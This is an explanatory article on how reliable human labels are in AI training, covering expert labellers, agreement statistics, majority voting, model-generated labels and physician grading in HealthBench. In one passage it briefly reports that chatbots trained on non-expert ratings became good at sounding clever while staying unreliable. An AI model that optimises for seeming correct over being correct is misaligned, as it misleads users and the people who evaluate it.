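# How reliable human labels are in AI training now that experts write them

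## What human labels are and who now writes them

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gains most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. This alone does not make it a useful assistant, because the internet contains both good and bad tax advice, and learning to predict text does not teach the model to prefer the good advice. Developers therefore add a later stage of training in which people write the reply a good assistant would give, pick the better of two replies, or mark a reply wrong. A *label* is a human judgement that developers attach to data and use to train or test a model, and a *labeller* is the person who makes it.

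The training software treats labels as correct. If a labeller accepts a wrong answer, the software usually has nothing else to check it against, so the reliability of labels limits what the training can achieve. For years developers relied largely on *crowd workers*, people who sign up online for short tasks and need no proof of specialist knowledge. Developers now buy a growing share of their labels from *expert labellers*, such as doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers, whom they hire for their professional or academic knowledge of the subject.

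### Four kinds of label

Suppose a freelance designer buys a laptop for $2,000, uses it for work 60 per cent of the time, and asks a chatbot how much of the price she can deduct. If the law where she lives allows her to deduct only the work share, the right answer is $1,200.

The most direct label is an *example answer*, in which a labeller writes the whole reply, with the figure, the reason and a suitable tone. Training on these answers, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, given the question and the words so far, each next word of the labeller's reply becomes more probable. The model learns to reproduce the $1,200, but also the reply's length, manner and any mistakes, because the procedure rewards only closeness to the text.

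A *comparison* asks for less. The labeller reads two replies that a model has produced and picks one. Say that reply A gives $1,200 in two blunt lines, while reply B gives $2,000 with a warm and thorough explanation. One such choice carries little information, so developers collect many thousands and train a *reward model* on them, a second model whose only job is to score replies. In the usual version, if the reward model gives the two replies scores r_A and r_B, its predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is

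1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers either one is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring reply to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labellers' actual choices. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more probable. A few people's choices therefore influence many replies that no human reads. A crowd worker who does not know the tax rule may well prefer B.

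With an *answer key*, the label is only the stored answer, here "$1,200". The model attempts the question many times, and a program compares each final figure with the key, scoring a match 1 and anything else 0. Reinforcement learning, the general term for training by trial and score, then makes the matching attempts more probable. If the key mistakenly lists $2,000, every correct attempt scores 0.

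Most professional work does not end in a single figure, so developers score it with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the laptop question might give 5 points for the figure of $1,200, 3 for explaining that only the work share counts, and 2 for advising the designer to keep a record of her use. A reply that gives the right figure and reason but doesn't mention records scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8, and that number replaces the 1 or 0 in reinforcement learning. Often an *automated grader*, a model that scores answers in place of a human, applies the criteria. The expert writes the rubric once and may never see the replies that are scored with it.

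The same kinds of answer keys and rubrics are also used to test models. A test set, or benchmark, is a collection of questions with keys or rubrics that nobody is supposed to train on. A model's score is the share of points it earns.

One worker may produce several kinds of label in an afternoon. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title means roughly "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions a user might ask a chatbot, writing the ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

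### The move to expert labellers

Katya's employer was Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells AI developers the training data its contractors make. According to 凤凰网, three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match foreign engineers with technology firms, and changed course when one AI developer after another asked for professionals who could produce training data. Contrary Research, an investor's research site, reports that Mercor's experts now supply example answers for fine-tuning, human feedback, rubrics, model evaluation, and practice environments for reinforcement learning.

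The pay figures come almost entirely from Mercor. Its page for experts gives an average of $111 an hour, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on what doctors and lawyers earn from this work. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, puts the average at around $125, and elsewhere on its site the company claims more than $95. For AI trainers in general, Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* estimates a US average of $31 an hour as of early 2026, based on rates and listings on three job sites.

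On those numbers, an expert labeller earns roughly three to four times the general rate. But the numbers come from job listings, and some workers report getting far less than advertised. The $31 average also includes experts (the best-paid listings exceed $100), so it overstates what a crowd worker makes. The $12 to $25 that Dagens PS gives for simple tasks is probably a better comparison.

The figures for Mercor's size also rest on the company's word. Foody claims a network of more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers. Far fewer work at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each per day, or a little over an hour's work at the stated average rate, which adds up to eight to nine hours over a seven-day week. The claims are at least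 consistent with each other, and they describe a side job. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes two people who work this way, a school social worker in Florida who puts in 20 hours a week after her day job and a hospital doctor who adds about ten. Others have no day job, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) includes laid-off corporate staff and underemployed writers in the same workforce.

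xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows the change inside a single developer. Unlike most competitors it employed its own labellers, under the title of "AI tutors". In September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of them, as DealStreetAsia's *Musk's xAI fires hundreds of data annotators* relayed from Business Insider. The Information described the cut as part of a turn towards people with deep experience in areas such as coding, finance and medicine. The email to staff, which Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes, was blunt: "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". xAI announced in public that it would enlarge its specialist team tenfold.

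It is unclear whether the company ever reached that number. In the first months of 2026 it recruited accountants, scientists and comedians to improve its chatbot Grok on subjects from taxes to humour, but in June it paused hiring of specialists. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* cites unnamed insiders who called the pause temporary and blamed it at least partly on an overloaded personnel department.

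The usual reason for paying experts so much more is that models now make mistakes other labellers can't spot. Anyone could spot a garbled sentence, which was once a chatbot's typical mistake. But when a chatbot suggests a plausible deduction under the wrong tax rule, a labeller who doesn't know the rule sees two well-written replies and chooses by style. As a result, according to 凤凰网, chatbots that had learned from people's ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for real work. Programming avoided this problem because a computer can run a piece of code to test whether it works. Financial analysis has no such test, so developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for judging the work.

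Even experts now have trouble writing problems that models can't solve. Mercor's contractors write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who does similar work for the data company Surge AI, said he wrote problems that he was sure no model would solve for two years, then watched the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour.

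That explains why a general worker's label might be worthless on a hard question, but it doesn't show that an expert's label is right. The companies that make the argument also sell the experts' services. A medical degree is evidence about the person who holds it, but the training software receives only the label, which may not be one person's work. The social worker in El Cronista belongs to a team of 40 that writes tasks from fictional case files. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information. Even when experts are involved, the right one may not have looked at the work at the right stage.

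### Right, repeatable, independent

The quality of a label can mean whether it is right, whether another labeller would give the same one, or whether the labeller reached it without help from a model. For the laptop question, the key "$1,200" is right if the law allows exactly the work share. It is repeatable if a second accountant, working alone, also arrives at $1,200. It is independent if the accountant who wrote it worked it out instead of copying a chatbot's answer.

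A label can be correct without being independent. If an accountant copies the right answer, $1,200, from a chatbot, that label is useless for checking the chatbot. Independence is also hard to keep when experts look for questions that a model gets wrong, because the model's answer will differ from the expert's whether the model or the expert is wrong.

Of the three, repeatability is the cheapest to measure, since it takes only a second labeller and no knowledge of the truth. Researchers report it as *agreement*, the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who each accept most answers will often accept the same ones, even if neither reads them. *Cohen's kappa* removes the luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, gives the formula as

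κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two accountants each judge the same 100 replies to tax questions.

| | Second accountant accepts | Second accountant rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accountant accepts | 60 | 10 | 70 |
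| First accountant rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 20 = 80 replies, so P_o is 0.80. Each accepts 70 per cent and rejects 30 per cent. If they did so at random, both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the replies and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so P_e is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. By one common convention that counts as "moderate", although James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

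Kappa also depends heavily on the mix of replies. Suppose the accountants again agree on 80 replies, but this time they accept all 80, with the other 20 split evenly as before. Each now accepts 90 per cent, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11. When a model is so strong that nearly every reply is acceptable, two careful labellers can therefore agree most of the time and still get a very low kappa.

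Agreement between the accountants shows only the minimum number of wrong labels. If each reply is either acceptable or not, one accountant is wrong wherever the two split, so the 20 splits in the table mean that at least 20 of the 200 labels are wrong. There may be more, because both accountants can be wrong about a reply they agree on.

To see why, suppose that both accountants learned from the same outdated guide, which let a taxpayer deduct the full price once work use exceeded half. Both therefore accept replies that tell the designer to deduct $2,000. If 15 of the 60 replies they both accepted rely on the old rule, a quarter of those acceptances are wrong, but agreement is still 0.80 and kappa is still 0.52. If the accountants then settled their remaining disagreements by consulting the guide, kappa would rise to 1 and the 15 errors would remain.

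The guide has produced a *systematic error*, which goes in the same direction each time. A *random error*, such as a misread figure, varies from item to item, and adding labellers reduces it. If three labellers each err on 10 per cent of items independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8 per cent. If they all err on the same 10 per cent because they trust the same guide, the vote is wrong on 10 per cent, and would be even with three hundred such labellers.

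Expert labellers may be especially prone to this, since people in one profession tend to share textbooks, examinations and habits. James warns that homogeneous groups of experts can agree closely while amplifying a shared bias, and that biased or oversimplified instructions can have the same effect. Tight deadlines can also raise agreement by pushing everyone towards the same shortcut. Low agreement does not always mean careless work. If the designer's question leaves out which country she lives in, two good accountants may give different but defensible answers.

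### What researchers disclose about their labellers

Readers need to know who the labellers were to guess whether they share a blind spot. Developers seldom publish that information, but academic researchers are supposed to. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how often researchers do. Their survey covers 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The papers appeared at the field's main conferences and in one of its journals between 2018 and 2025.

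| Share of labelling tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers were crowd workers | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Labellers had specialised knowledge | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| Task needed no specialised knowledge | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| Expertise relevant but not stated | 14.1% | 13.3% |
| Pay not mentioned | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Exact pay given | 18.1% | 31.8% |

The upper rows are the best evidence of the move to experts that doesn't come from companies with a commercial interest. In published research, the share of tasks given to crowd workers fell by nearly half, and the share given to specialists nearly doubled.

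Kunilovskaya and colleagues count expertise as reported for 86.5 per cent of tasks across all years, but that figure overstates disclosure because it includes the 1,061 tasks that needed no expertise. Among the 1,606 tasks where expertise could matter, papers left it unstated for 361, or 22 per cent. That share fell from 34 per cent in the earlier period to 20 per cent in the later one, an improvement the table does not show. Papers reported pay less often. Even in the later period, they gave a rate for fewer than a third of tasks, and for more than a third they did not say whether anyone was paid.

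Papers explain even less about how the labelling was done. They reported training the labellers for fewer than one task in five. For about three in four, they gave no method for settling disagreements, though some of these tasks had only one labeller and so no disagreements to settle. Studies that used human judgement to evaluate a model's output disclosed less than studies that built a dataset for others to use.

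These percentages are based on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that Kunilovskaya and colleagues used to extract the details from every paper. They first tried it on 72 tasks, where it matched the settled human labels about as well as two human readers matched each other. For the level of expertise, agreement was low in both cases, as two humans chose the same category only 52 per cent of the time and the model matched the settled label 53 per cent of the time. The direction of change is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The researchers also searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mention human labelling, which probably makes disclosure look better than it is across the field.

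### Public test sets as a substitute

Outside researchers have little hope of drawing a sample of commercial training data and having other experts recheck it, when even the people who write the labels may not know who is buying them. According to 凤凰网, Katya's managers at Mercor called the buyer "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

Public test sets are the closest thing to private training data that outsiders can inspect. Anyone can download many of them, recheck the answer keys and count the mistakes. Largely the same kinds of professionals write both, composing hard questions in their own field with an answer key or a rubric. Sometimes the same company produces both. Mercor, for example, sells training data and promotes its own benchmark, APEX-Agents. If physicians or chemists make a certain kind of mistake in a public test, they can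 presumably make it in private work too.

The error rate of a public exam can't be taken as the error rate of training data. People who write a test set expect strangers to go through it and may check it more carefully than a training set many times its size. But they often choose questions for their difficulty, and experts are more likely to make mistakes on hard questions. The first tendency lowers the exam's error rate relative to the training data's and the second raises it, and nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is stronger. Developers may also discard suspect labels before training begins, or pay for several rounds of review, as Mercor did on Katya's project, without publishing how many errors the review caught.

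The substitution is weakest for example answers and comparisons, because test sets consist mainly of questions with answer keys or rubrics. An answer key that someone can look up and refute is much easier to audit than a professional's preference for one reply over another.

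## Crowd workers, students, experts and models labelling the same texts

To find out whether cheaper labellers make more mistakes than experts, researchers have to give several groups the same texts and much the same instructions, because counting the mistakes in an expert-written test set measures only the experts. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, using 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. They also trained models on each group's labels to see whether better labellers produce a better model. The models are small and the data is academic, but outsiders can't run this comparison on the private data behind commercial chatbots.

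### Four sets of labels for the same restaurant reviews

In the simpler of two tasks, labellers picked the topics that a sentence expressed an opinion on (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and marked each opinion as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the topic. For "The soup was cold but our waiter was lovely", the simpler labels are negative for food and positive for service, and in the harder task labellers also mark "soup" and "waiter".

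Thirty crowd workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, earned £9 an hour. Three of them labelled each sentence for each task. Computer science students did the same for course credit, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, labelled every sentence five times. A majority vote decided the final label in each of these three groups. One PhD student with experience of this kind of work provided the expert labels.

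Two experienced labellers separately wrote an answer key for 924 other sentences. For each task, Donhauser and colleagues then trained three models on each group's labels and gave a fourth model, Gemma again, 50 labelled examples in its prompt. They scored all four against the key with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. A perfect score is 100. They also used F1 to measure agreement between labellers.

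| | Crowd workers | Students | Gemma | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group, simple task | 79.0 | 63.4 | 97.2 | one labeller |
| Agreement within the group, exact words | 32.4 | 50.5 | 90.2 | one labeller |
| Average score of the four models, simple task | 82.1 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Average score of the four models, exact words | 57.0 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 65.1 |

On the simple task, it made little difference who wrote the labels. On the harder one, models trained on the expert's labels scored 8 points higher than those trained on the crowd's and nearly 4 points higher than those trained on the students'. Some of the crowd's shortfall probably came from the voting rule, which kept a label only if most labellers chose the same topic, sentiment and words. If three workers marked "soup", "the soup" and "soup was cold", no label was kept. The crowd and student sets contained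 noticeably fewer labels than the expert's. The expert's advantage over the crowd was practice with the rules for where a phrase begins and ends, which is a very different kind of expertise from a doctor's knowledge of medicine.

The expert set is also the weakest part of the design. A single PhD student labelled it, so the study can't measure agreement between experts or separate expertise from one person's habits. The student was reviewing labels from an earlier project, whose final versions the same student had helped to settle, and left 1,333 sentences unchanged, revised 92 and removed 10. The student may also have shared conventions with the two experienced labellers who wrote the key, which would have given models trained on the expert set an advantage. Across all the models, the only statistically significant difference on the harder task was between crowd workers and students. An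 advantage for experts is plausible here, but one PhD student's labels can't establish it.

Agreement was a poor guide to which labels were useful for training. Gemma's labels agreed almost perfectly across runs, yet they trained models about as well as labels from the students, who agreed with each other far less. Running a model five times mostly repeats its mistakes. On the simple task, the students had the lowest agreement, but their labels were as good for training as any others.

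### What a majority vote can repair

Two students had misread the instructions. When a sentence didn't mention a topic, they marked the topic as neutral instead of leaving it blank. Agreement fell to about 50 in two of the five batches and stayed above 80 in the other three, which suggests that the two bad batches each had one of these students. If so, the other two students in each batch outvoted the mistake, but if both students who made it had been in the same batch, they would have outvoted the one who understood the task.

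Crowds can do so well because majority voting corrects some individual mistakes. Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time, about as often as one expert who is right 90 per cent of the time. With five such workers, the majority is right 94.2 per cent of the time.

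When each worker is right less than half the time, adding workers makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, and a majority of five with probability 0.317. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so workers do worse than that only when something misleads them. For example, a warm and thorough explanation of the wrong tax rule might mislead them.

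The case for crowd labels dates from a time when labelling tasks were seldom misleading. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, five language tasks that experts had already labelled. The workers judged the emotion in a text, how similar two words were, whether one sentence followed from another, the order of events, and which sense of a word a writer meant. *Cheap and Fast* reports high agreement between the workers and the experts on all five tasks. Any fluent reader can attempt these questions, so most workers probably started well above 50 per cent accuracy.

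In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), six crowd workers from Prolific labelled a test set of 1,200 German TikTok comments from the accounts of six political parties. They had to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy, and each comment received three or six votes. A domain expert then relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers.

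The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3 per cent of the 120 comments, for a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.73. Agreement was 96.3 per cent on the 81 comments where the workers had been unanimous and 71.8 per cent on the 39 where they had split. The sample is small, and a rough 95 per cent interval for the overall figure runs from 81 to 93 per cent.

The expert agreed more with individual workers (mean kappa 0.65) than the workers did with one another (0.47), as would be expected if each worker was applying roughly the expert's standard but making different mistakes. If the workers had shared a misunderstanding that the expert didn't, they should have agreed more with each other than with the expert. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.47 covers all 1,200 comments and the expert's sample held a larger share of hostile ones, which can shift kappa by itself. It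 is still decent evidence that taking a vote among the workers was the right method for this task.

### When labellers share a mistake

Majority voting can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, like the one the accountants took from their outdated guide. Suppose each worker is still right 80 per cent of the time, but on one comment in ten an unclear instruction leads everyone to the same wrong answer. On the remaining comments, the workers err independently and are each right about 89 per cent of the time. A majority of three is then right on 86.9 per cent of all comments, compared with 89.6 per cent if all errors were independent, and adding workers can't raise accuracy above 90 per cent.

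*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found that crowd workers' ratings were skewed in one direction. The researchers collected 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the paper, rated the conversations on 21 measures, such as whether the supporter asked questions or dismissed the other person's feelings. Crowd workers had rated the same conversations. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. The median kappa across the measures was 0.58 among the experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd.

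The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. Averaging several workers' ratings did not close the gap, and neither did brief training. The workers who rated one of the four sets of conversations had received up to an hour of training with feedback, but they were still less consistent than the experts.

One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everyone's. One of four crowd workers agreed with the experts, while the other three saw validation, encouragement to say more, and understanding.

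It isn't obvious that the experts were right. For six of the measures, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support, and the crowd agreed with those ratings more closely (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Experts suit a developer who wants a chatbot to follow a theory of good communication, but one who wants users to feel understood has some reason to prefer the crowd. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the support-seekers may have agreed because both were being polite, which wouldn't make either correct. Agreement among the experts calls for similar caution, since one of the three had trained with another.

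The Dawid-Skene method, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, gives more weight to workers who appear more accurate, whereas a simple majority vote counts all workers equally. It needs no answer key. It first treats the majority answers as provisionally true and uses them to estimate each worker's error rates, for example how often a worker says "hostile" when a comment is hostile and how often when it isn't. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability that each comment is hostile, re-estimates the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

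In the simplest case, where yes and no are equally common and a worker has the same accuracy p on both, a vote for "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by p / (1 − p), and a vote for "no" divides them by the same amount. Suppose a worker with an estimated accuracy of 95 per cent votes "yes" and two workers at 70 per cent vote "no". The odds of "yes" are

(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.7 / 0.3)² = 19 ÷ 5.44 ≈ 3.5,

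which is a probability of about 78 per cent. A plain majority would have chosen "no". The vote of a worker at 50 per cent changes nothing, and the vote of a worker at 40 per cent counts slightly against the answer that worker gave.

The method can therefore get some use even from a misled worker, but only while enough of the others are right. If most workers misread the instructions in the same way, the provisional answers contain that mistake from the start, so the workers who made it look accurate and a worker who read the instructions properly looks careless.

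Dawid-Skene can also miss individual quirks. In the main round of the TikTok study, one worker marked 37 per cent of comments as hostile, while the others marked between 16 and 29 per cent. The method can correct for a worker who is strict in general, but this worker was strict mainly on certain subjects. The worker flagged 65 per cent of comments on welfare and economic competition, against 18 to 33 per cent for the others, but was in line with everyone else on comments cheering for the anti-immigration party AfD. In its basic form, Dawid-Skene gives each worker one set of error rates for all subjects, so it would miss this difference.

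### Models as labellers

Models can also label texts, at far lower cost than people. In the TikTok study, crowd workers labelled 3,800 comments for training, with one worker per comment, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and scored them against the crowd's majority labels on the test set. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average of F1 for hostile comments and F1 for all others.

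| Training labels | Cost of labels | Scores of the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowd workers | $316 | 0.725 to 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.724 to 0.760 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 to 0.771 |

With equal numbers of labels, classifiers trained on crowd labels and on model labels performed similarly. When GPT-5.2 labelled the whole collection, three of the four classifiers beat their human-trained versions, by 0.024 to 0.045, and the fourth did worse. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, roughly matched the crowd's only when it labelled the whole collection. Each human label came from a single crowd worker, so voting or expert labelling might have produced better training sets. Collecting three votes per comment would have roughly tripled the cost of human labelling, which was already eleven times the cost of model labelling.

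The classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90 per cent confident in 11 to 30 per cent of their errors, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for those trained on human labels. A moderation team that rechecks only the cases where the classifier is unsure would therefore miss more errors. Every model set-up the researchers tried also flagged hostility in comments about border control far more often than the human labellers did. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 49 percentage points. The expert, who labelled 120 comments, also flagged hostility less often than Qwen3.5 did. They disagreed on 29 comments, and in 26 of those the model had called the comment hostile and the expert had not.

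Taking more votes from the same model corrects few such errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,000 items from five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, all with labels that experts had agreed on. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 68 per cent accuracy when they answered once. Taking the majority of five answers added 0.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for Gemini. By comparison, the majority vote of five independent labellers, each 68 per cent accurate, would be right about 81 per cent of the time on a two-way question.

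Mixing models worked better. Tseng and colleagues showed three different models each other's reasoning and let them revise their labels, which raised both accuracy and agreement. By the end, the models agreed almost perfectly on every dataset, including on many wrong labels. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its first answer, even when the other two were right. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their accuracy doesn't show what current models can do in these fields.

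It is also unclear whether models label more like experts or more like crowds. In the empathy study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' median rating with a kappa of 0.60, about as well as the experts matched each other. But its prompt included three conversations that the experts had already scored, so it had examples of how these particular people rate. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) summarises a broader 2025 test by Bavaresco and colleagues, in which labels from 11 models on 20 language tasks agreed more closely with those of non-experts than with those of experts. A developer who wants to replace an expert with a model has to check the model against experts on the same task.

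### When to rewrite the question instead

Sometimes labels are unreliable because of how the question is framed. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten crowd workers whether a comment was anti-immigrant and got a kappa of 0.175, barely above chance. They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With the new questions, chance-corrected agreement was 0.49 on a pilot of 200 comments and 0.43 on the next 950.

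The questions can't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also recruited new workers and dropped two of the eight, one for disagreeing too much with the rest. GPT-5.2 provides a cleaner comparison, since the same model answered both versions. Splitting the question cut the share of welfare comments it flagged from 62 to 34 per cent and raised its agreement with the human labels, averaged across topics, from 74 to 79 per cent. Some of that gain probably came from a better definition, because the one-question prompt also included an instruction to count opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant.

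Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same effect in political science. They took 14 labelling tasks from published studies, with 100 texts for each, and gave the same written rules to 165 crowd workers, 13 models and themselves (three PhD students). Texts that the PhD students disagreed on also tended to divide the crowd workers and the models. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among the humans and between humans and capable models.

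The researchers conclude that much disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a human label shouldn't automatically be preferred when a model disagrees with it. The first conclusion is well supported. The second needs some care, because humans and models might mislabel the same hard text for the same bad reason, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the error. Even with good rules, the crowd workers agreed with the PhD students much less than the models did.

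Even trained students can agree on a reading that an expert would reject. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students classify sentences from TED talks as expressing a feeling, judging someone's behaviour or assessing a thing. One student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" an assessment of a thing, and another labelled it a judgement of behaviour. The researchers attribute part of the disagreement to the guidelines, which didn't specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies. In talks about entertainment, the students agreed fairly well on which sentences were evaluative at all, but agreement was among the lowest in the study once the researchers added a trained linguist's labels. The comparison used only one linguist, so the students' shared reading may have been defensible.

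Whether a developer should pay for more votes, a clearer question or experts depends on why the labels go wrong. More votes are better when any attentive reader can do the task and labellers make different mistakes, as they seem to have done with the TikTok comments. If good labellers disagree because the question is vague, clarifying it helps crowds, experts and models alike, while more votes would only measure the disagreement more precisely. Expertise looks worth its price when the task follows detailed conventions, such as marking exact phrases, or when first impressions tend to err in the same direction and the developer wants the professional standard.

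None of these studies compares crowds with experts on questions that require professional knowledge. Tseng and colleagues excluded crowd workers because they doubted that such workers could label specialist material satisfactorily. Arithmetic supports their doubt where a plausible wrong answer fools most non-specialists, because adding more of them then makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

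## Physicians grading medical answers

Medicine has some of the best public evidence on how often experts disagree about an AI's answers. In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test it built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or health professional. National Law Review's *HealthBench* counts 48,562 rubric criteria for judging the chatbot's next reply. For part of the test, at least two physicians graded each reply.

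HealthBench is a public test, so its grades show how physicians apply a rubric, not how carefully anyone checks private training data.

### How a reply earns points

Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. A reply that meets a criterion gains up to 10 points, or loses up to 10 if the criterion describes a mistake. An automated grader, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, takes the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and marks whether the reply meets that criterion. The score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible.

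Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, illustrates the deductions with a rubric for a diabetic patient who is afraid of insulin injections. The rubric's positive criteria add up to 22 points, and a reply loses 8 points for inventing medical information. A reply that meets every positive criterion but also invents medical information scores (22 − 8) / 22, or 0.64.

One HealthBench criterion, for a conversation about acute chest pain originally in Brazilian Portuguese, gives 9 points to a reply that tells the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and tested two versions of this criterion on replies from 18 models, which each answered the question three times. None of the 54 replies earned the points when they only translated the criterion into Japanese, but 48 did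 when they changed it to ask for 119, the Japanese ambulance number.

The other six replies told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department, but didn't give the number. Even with a rubric, which leaves less room for opinion, one physician might accept that as the same advice while another might insist that a frightened person needs the number.

### How often physicians agree

According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the original HealthBench paper reported 55 to 75 per cent agreement between physicians, and agreement in the same range between physicians and the automated grader. A simple count shows higher agreement, with physicians split on only 22.5 per cent of cases, where each case is one criterion applied to one reply. The figures probably differ because OpenAI used *macro F1*, a stricter measure of agreement.

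A stricter measure is needed because physicians marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time. A lazy grader who marked everything as met would agree with them on 77 per cent of grades without reading a word. Macro F1 prevents this by averaging the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", as the TikTok study did for hostile and other comments. For two graders, the formula for each label is

F1 = 2 × (cases where both chose the label) / (2 × (cases where both chose it) + cases where they split).

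The lazy grader gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

Suppose two physicians grade 100 cases, with totals close to those in HealthBench.

| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| First physician: not met | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The two physicians agree on 78 of 100 cases. F1 is 132/154, or 0.86, for "met" and 24/46, or 0.52, for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.69. Cohen's kappa is about 0.38. Agreement is weaker on "not met". When one physician gives that grade, the other agrees only 12 times out of 23.

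GPT-4.1's grades had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' grades. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. By this measure, the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The physicians graded only 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, so these figures may not hold for the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

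Physicians disagree at similar rates in their ordinary work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies were concordant 75.3 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent for borderline abnormal cells.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas tested several explanations for why physicians' grades disagree, using 60,896 grades that 186 physicians gave to 29,511 cases. One explanation was that some physicians are stricter than others, in which case a developer could remove much of the disagreement by hiring different physicians.

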